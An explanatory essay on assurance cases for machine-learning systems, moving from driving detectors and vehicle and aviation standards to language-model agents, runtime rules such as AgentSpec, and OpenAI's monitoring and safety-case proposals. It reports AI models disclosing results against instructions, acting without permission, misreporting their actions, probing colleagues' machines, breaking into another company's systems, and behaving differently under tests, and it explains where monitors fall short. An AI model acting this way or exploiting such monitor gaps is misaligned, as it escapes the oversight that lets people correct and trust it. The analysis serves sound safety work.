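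With no data, the estimate is one half and the uncertainty is 1. As data accumulate, the estimate approaches the observed rate and the uncertainty approaches zero. If the car can't determine which situation it is in, CUBICS divides the observation among the possible situations. For example, if rain is 80% likely, one failure counts as 0.8 of a failure in the rain and 0.2 in the dry. An overall estimate weights each situation by how often it occurs.

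In a simulation with eight situations and known failure rates, the estimates converged on the true values over 5,000 cycles. Herd and colleagues then trained an object detector on a public collection of driving images and counted the people it found in the 10,000 validation images:

| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated success rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
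| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.0833 |

The pooled figure of 65.3% looks very certain, but it doesn't show that the result was poor in fog. When Herd and colleagues instead combined the separate situations into one estimate, they got the same 65.3% with about 21 times the uncertainty.

They treat fog at dawn or dusk as a situation that needs more testing or should be excluded from the operating domain. The 22 observations may already justify more concern. If they are independent, a standard calculation puts the success rate between about 10% and 44%, well below the rate in clear daylight. But several of the 22 people may have been in the same image, and the range should then be wider.

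To use CUBICS on the road, someone would have to label recorded images later or rely on another sensor to tell whether each answer was right. The method gives old observations the same weight as new ones, so counts from before a retraining would distort the estimate. It also counts a missed pedestrian in front of the car the same as one far away. The number of situations grows quickly with the number of conditions. Ten conditions with three values each give 59,049 situations, most of which would have little or no data.

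### Why doubts don't multiply away

The doubts that remain after each piece of evidence can be multiplied only if the pieces are independent. Suppose a test, a proof and a monitor trial each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous fault in a detector. If they are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1%. But if all three use the same collection of images, and there is a 5% chance that the collection lacks the conditions that expose the fault, the chance that all three miss it is at least 5%.

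Redundant sensors have the same problem. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that if five independent sensors each detect 90% of objects, a majority vote detects 99.1%. But if 5% of objects resemble nothing in the training data and all five sensors miss them, the majority detects only about 94.9%, even if each sensor still detects 90% overall. The vote then misses nearly six times as many objects as it would if the sensors were independent, and testing the sensors one at a time would not reveal the difference.

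Doubts about different claims can add up. If each of the five narrower claims is 99% certain, the top claim could be as little as 95% certain. Engineers can improve on this worst case by showing where the evidence is independent. To show this, they need to record which data, tools, models and people each piece of evidence depends on.

### Looking for reasons to be wrong

Critics say assurance cases invite confirmation bias. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is, and that they should try to show that it is unsafe instead. One example that supports her argument is the Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers involved, and that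 the people responsible for the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years.

A common way to account for doubt is to list defeaters (reasons a claim may be wrong) next to the claims they threaten, and to leave each claim open until someone has answered them. Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest writing a counter-case that tries to refute the claim. SACE requires a reviewer independent of the design team, who may have to come from another organisation when the risk is high.

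These measures help only if the people who use them have the freedom and the incentive to object. A team can list weak defeaters, answer them all and leave out a serious one. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that a detailed process for finding defeaters systematically is still a research problem. A regulator can partly compensate by asking which defeaters changed the design, because a list that changed nothing may have been written for show.

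### What the rules for road vehicles ask

Standards and regulations differ in whether they require an assurance case and in which learned components they cover. Several were due to change during 2026, so readers may need to check for later editions.

UL 4600, a voluntary American standard whose third edition appeared in March 2023, requires a safety case and an independent assessment of it. Companies must also define safety performance indicators, which measure whether a claim in the safety case still holds, and track them after deployment. The standard doesn't set a required level of vehicle safety or prohibit any learning technique. It doesn't cover vehicles that depend on a human driver to supervise them.

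ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024 to extend its vehicle safety standards to AI. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO uses when a full international standard isn't ready. The specification calls for an assurance argument about the AI system and includes measures during operation, such as field monitoring. It concentrates on machine learning in mass-produced vehicles. It doesn't cover the development of AI outside the vehicle and has no specific guidance for software tools that use AI.

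UN rules are binding in the countries that apply them. Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that drive themselves on motorway-type roads. The system must detect its own failures and the limits of its operating domain, check that the driver is available, and ask the driver to take over when needed. If the driver doesn't respond, the car performs a minimal risk manoeuvre. The regulation governs how the vehicle behaves, so it doesn't single out learned components. It doesn't cover city streets or cars without a driver.

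A broader UN regulation on automated driving was in draft in January 2026, with a vote due that June. The draft calls for an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, a safety case, tests, and monitoring and reporting once the vehicles are in service. It too regulates the vehicle without excluding particular kinds of learning. A separate regulation covers driver assistance.

### What the rules for aviation ask

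Aviation authorities decide what to accept based on how a component learns and how much authority it has. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance for applications that assist people or work in a team with them. EASA asks for monitoring to check that inputs stay within the operating domain and outputs within their expected performance, with a warning to users when they don't. It also asks operators to record data for a continuing safety assessment. In November 2025, EASA proposed its first detailed rules on AI trustworthiness, with consultation open until February 2026.

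The proposal covers systems trained with supervised or unsupervised learning. It excludes advanced automation that acts without human oversight, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. EASA's 2024 guidance also excludes components that continue learning in service. EASA's approach could therefore cover a fixed image classifier that advises a pilot, but it would not cover a network that flies the aircraft alone.

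SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE have been writing a joint process standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for developing and certifying aviation products that use machine learning. It was still a draft at the end of 2025. The draft starts with models that engineers train on labelled data and then freeze, so it leaves out models that keep learning in service. Because the standard concerns development, it covers run-time monitors mainly as part of the system's design.

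ASTM F3269 offers run-time assurance as another route for unmanned aircraft, but engineers can use it only where they can specify safe behaviour without specifying what the learned component should do.

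## Can the same evidence be produced for language-model agents?

Engineers can specify only part of what counts as safe behaviour for a language-model agent. An agent here is a language model that acts through software tools. It reads a request, chooses an action such as running a program or sending an email, receives the result and chooses the next action, sometimes for days. Ordinary software carries out the actions, so engineers can record them all and block some, but deciding which to block is much harder.

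### The five claims, applied to an agent

The braking car's state could be described by a speed and a gap. An agent's state includes the files it has changed, the accounts it can use, the messages it has sent and whatever other programs are doing as a result. Parts of this are easier to measure than a gap on a road, because a computer can read a file exactly. But nobody has a complete list of places to look. For example, a log of the agent's actions would include an email it sent but not who forwarded it.

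The boundary between safe and unsafe states depends partly on what the user intended. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob. The payment is routine if it goes to the user's son Bob, as intended, but a mistake if the agent picks a new colleague with the same name, even though the amount and type of transaction are the same. The boundary also differs between organisations. An agent that adjusts drug doses without asking might be acceptable in a research laboratory but not in a hospital.

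An operator can check an agent's model version, instructions and permissions much as one checks a car's software. But many agents also keep notes that change during the run and influence what they do later. An agent that engineers checked in the morning may behave differently by the evening, even though every approved file still matches its hash.

Agents differ most from vehicles in their recoverable set. If an agent deletes a table, the system is still recoverable if a backup exists, but a disclosure usually can't be undone. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal test in which a model posted its results on a public site, despite instructions to share them only within the company. Staff closed the post quickly, but several outsiders had already read it and used the method in their own work. The last recoverable state was the one before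 the post, so only a check before posting could have kept the results private.

Agents have one advantage over cars, because most software tasks can wait. Delaying an action by a minute usually just means the task finishes a minute later. But some tasks are dangerous to leave half done, such as a payment run that has debited one set of accounts and not yet credited the other. These tasks need a planned fallback, as a vehicle does.

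### A rule that a program can enforce

Take the rule "no write to the production database without a recorded approval". If x stands for a particular change, engineers can write it as

□(write(x) → ◆approve(x)),

where □ means "always" and ◆ means "at some earlier point". The rule concerns only the present and the past, so a monitor can give a definite verdict at every event. If the trace contains an approval for change 17, the monitor lets write 17 through. If the agent then tries write 18, for which there is no approval, the monitor refuses it. Because the monitor sits between the agent and the database, it prevents the violation instead of reporting it afterwards.

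Engineers still have to verify that every route to the database passes through the monitor and that the agent can't create approvals itself. Each approval should also cover one exact change, for example by storing the change's hash. These checks don't show that an approval was sensible, because someone who approves 200 changes a day may have stopped reading them.

A monitor cannot directly check the rule "the agent does not mislead its user", because whether a statement misleads depends on the facts, on what the user already knows and on what the user will infer. "All the tests pass" can be true and still mislead if the agent deleted the test that failed. A monitor can check the narrower rule that if the final report claims the tests passed, the log must contain a successful test run after the last change to the code. That check would expose an invented test run, but not the deleted test.

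The narrower rule would still be useful. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model. In an interview quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the company's head of safety systems explained that the model was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. A program can compare a report of actions with a log and require permission for listed actions, but it can't decide what a user would have wanted to be asked about.

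Another option is to have a second language model judge the first one's actions. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) object in *GURU* that such a judge often shares the training history and blind spots of the model it judges. They want a check that can refuse an action, rather than an instruction to be careful. The paper describes their own company's product, which has this design, but the objection applies to any monitor trained on the same data as the component it checks.

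### What AgentSpec stopped and what it missed

AgentSpec is a language for writing such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a set of conditions and a response. For the payment to Bob, the trigger is a transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a fixed action, or have the model re-examine its own plan. Re-examination is the weakest response because it depends on the same model that caused the problem.

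Wang and colleagues tested the language on a programming agent with 750 risky requests, 30 in each of 25 categories, such as posting sensitive files online. They wrote one rule per category. The agent refused many of the requests and tried to run code for 422. The rules flagged 333 of those programs, or 79%.

The paper's headline figure of over 90% fits the data if one leaves out two categories, totaling 58 programs, in which the agent ran code but didn't include the flaw it had been asked to write. The rules flagged 91% of the remaining 364 programs. Of the 31 they missed, 22 belonged to a single category, code that leaks secrets indirectly, for instance through its timing. The rule for that category caught only 3 of 25 programs, which the average over categories doesn't show.

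The researchers then inspected the 333 flagged programs and let 58 run because they were harmless, so about one alarm in six was unnecessary. Every request in this test was meant to be risky, so the result doesn't show how often the rules would interrupt ordinary programming.

In a second test, with an agent that controls a household robot, the rules eliminated hazardous actions in all ten categories, but the share of safe tasks that the robot completed fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. In a third test, a driving system obeyed traffic law in all eight scenarios where it had previously broken the law. Checking a rule's conditions took less than 3 milliseconds on average, compared with about 25 seconds for a typical run of the programming agent.

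These are good results for a simple method, with the large qualification that the team wrote its rules from the test collection's own descriptions of the risks. They report developing the rules on a tenth of the cases and testing them on the rest, which guards against rules that fit only particular examples. This split doesn't show that people protecting a real agent would think of the right 25 categories.

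Writing rules by hand is slow, so the team also asked OpenAI's o1 model to write them. The model's rules caught 87.26% of the risky programs. One rule was meant to protect important system files but covered only files like those in its examples. For the household robot, the paper reports a recall of 70.96%, so the rules missed about 29% of the hazardous cases. (It also says the rules stopped 95.56% of hazardous cases, which contradicts the recall figure. Elsewhere it calls 95.56% the precision, the share of alarms that were justified.) One of these rules let the robot heat a kettle full of wine. Another banned pouring altogether, so the robot couldn't water the plants. In the driving test, the model's rules prevented five of the eight violations.

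Zheng and colleagues accept that language models can draft specifications, but they want people or tools to check each draft for contradictions and compare it with the system's observed behaviour. They would also keep the specifications under version control, because a rule that suits one version of the model may not suit a later one.

### Why tests before release show less

An agent's input can be any text, web page or file, so engineers can't define its operating domain as they might for a driverless taxi in one city. The same request can also lead to different actions on different days.

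Long tasks make this worse. If one action in 10,000 is harmful and actions are independent, a session of 20 actions has a 0.2% chance of including a harmful one, while a session of 1,000 actions has a 9.5% chance. Tests on short tasks would give the agent a very good score but provide little evidence of how safe it is over a working day.

Assuming independence is also optimistic, because an agent that meets an obstacle may keep trying. OpenAI's model took about an hour to find a way to post its results publicly. Earlier models had given up on the same task, so their record would not have revealed the problem, and neither would a half-hour test of the new model.

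*Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) reviews 262 papers on validating agents and describes five ways agents break the assumptions of ordinary testing. Repeating a test may give a different result. Failures often come from interactions between the model, its memory and its tools, so tests of the separate parts miss them. Requirements such as "escalate appropriately" are incomplete. Agents work with outside services and people, which a fixed test setup can't reproduce. Their behaviour can also change after release, as memory and software are updated and people change how they work.

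The least studied of these is whether evidence stays valid over time. It is the main subject of only 14 of the 262 papers, while 105 deal mainly with how well agents behave on tasks. The gap matters because a claim that a system is safe now depends on whether earlier evidence still applies.

Mirto and colleagues acknowledge the count's limits. One person screened the papers, the review covers work published up to March 2026, and it measures the amount of research without judging its quality. The choice of search terms could also have affected the totals. But one of the searches was specifically for papers on drift, so the search alone is unlikely to explain the shortage.

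### Tests that a model can recognise

A car's brakes work the same way whether or not anyone is testing them. A language model may behave differently if the input looks like a test. Suppose a model recognises a fraction q of all tests and behaves perfectly in those, while in the rest, and in real use, it does something harmful at a rate p. Testers will then observe harm at a rate of only (1 − q)p. If they run n tests and see no harm, the 3/n rule limits the rate that they observe, so the limit on the real rate is

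p ≤ 3/(n(1 − q)).

With 3,000 clean tests and q = 0, p is at most 0.1%. With q = 0.9, p could be as high as 1% after the same tests. As q approaches 1, the tests no longer put a useful limit on p, and running more of them doesn't help.

For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. When one item of each kind was drawn at random, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had rated the test item as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Models and people both found tests easier to spot when the transcripts showed agents using tools. Much more capable models have since replaced the ones studied, so these figures are probably a poor guide to current systems.

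They also don't give a value for q, because a model that can identify a test when asked may not think about it otherwise, or behave differently if it does. Engineers would need to measure both whether the model thinks about being tested without being asked and whether that changes its behaviour. In guidelines published in September 2026, OpenAI advises developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set thresholds that block further work. The Indian Express article on the guidelines, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, reports no thresholds or measurements.

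Building tests from real work is a partial remedy, because it gives a model fewer clues that it is being tested. OpenAI did this when deciding whether to bring back the model that had posted its results publicly.

### What OpenAI reports about its monitors

OpenAI had paused internal access to that model after several incidents. In some of them, each step looked acceptable by itself but the sequence led to something nobody would have approved. The company therefore added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions so far. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI also trained the model to keep following its instructions through longer tasks.

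To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of real internal tasks in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and that all the actions they missed were low-severity. It also reports that it had observed no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored limited access.

All of this is self-reported, and the account includes no counts. Even if 30 replays showed no serious misses, the true rate could still be as high as one in ten. The replays were also inexact, because the model didn't always repeat its original behaviour.

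The severity ratings are also open to question. In one action that the monitor missed, the model issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop on that machine, but the command timed out before it could run. In another, the model tried for no good reason to get into other employees' machines, and failed. If OpenAI rated these actions as minor because nothing came of them, it made the mistake of inferring safety from the absence of harm so far.

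The monitoring has since become much broader. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the version in use in August, after agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activations at every token, the small unit of text a model produces at each step. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the actions, the available reasoning and the order of events. OpenAI estimates that this adds 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. By November, OpenAI was monitoring every internal deployment that uses tools, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

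A monitor of this kind responds only after an agent has acted, so the agent has something like a stopping distance, measured in the actions it takes before it stops. In August, OpenAI's target was to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, staff then had up to 30 minutes to show that the alert was false before they were expected to pause the work. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the company has since built a control that stops research models within 35 seconds of an order. If both half-hour limits still apply, an agent that acts every ten seconds could take 360 actions before the order and three or four after it, so a faster stop would prevent very few of them. For actions that nobody can undo, a rule that blocks them beforehand is more useful than a monitor or a fast stop.

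### Reasoning as evidence

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they act, and monitors use it. If the reasoning contains a plan to cheat, a monitor can raise an alarm before the cheating happens. OpenAI uses the word *monitorability* for how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. (In run-time verification, the word describes a property that a monitor can settle, which is a different matter.)

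A model's written reasoning is fragile evidence because training can change it. If an automated grader rewards reasoning that looks harmless, the model may learn to write such reasoning while still cheating. OpenAI's September guidelines therefore advise developers to hide the reasoning from automated graders.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI has found monitoring harder as its models become more capable. The company proposes that developers agree on capability limits, and that the criteria for passing the first limit focus on whether people can still monitor the model. If the finding is right, a monitor's success on one model is weak evidence that it will work on the next, especially where the model has improved most. Rules that check the event trace avoid this problem because a database write looks the same however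 the model reasoned about it.

### Safety cases before training

The idea of writing an assurance case for an advanced AI model is a few years old. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan still call the debate about such cases nascent. Agents can pose risks before deployment because they already run code and use tools during training.

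OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model. Ideally these documents would be safety cases, which the company calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

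The guidelines call for transcripts that nobody can alter afterwards and live monitoring that misses as little as possible. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior managers should review each case, each with the power to veto the run, and that training should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time. The guidelines cover only training, so they don't address what a user would care about most, which is whether the agent working on their files is in a safe state now. thezvi, an independent commentator, doubts that full compliance would be enough but thinks it would be far better than current practice.

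The reviewers in this scheme work for the company whose training run they would be stopping, whereas SACE may require a reviewer from another organisation when the risk is high. OpenAI's proposal makes senior managers accountable for the safety case in their performance reviews. This may help, but those managers are presumably also responsible for delivering the model.

Some evidence suggests that OpenAI acts on what it finds. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra and, according to IT之家, halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training gained limited internet access on 20 September. Both decisions were costly, and a company has little reason to invent failures, so these reports are more credible than its reports of success. By November, OpenAI had added safety cases to its process and was training frontier models without live internet access, while teams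 of its strongest models tried to break out.

Outsiders can't yet check most of this evidence. The proposed capability limits would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom notes that OpenAI computes its published perplexity values with internal code, so third parties can't verify them. The unalterable transcripts could matter more, because an outside assessor with access to them could count the unwanted actions, compare them with the alerts and work out the monitor's miss rate.
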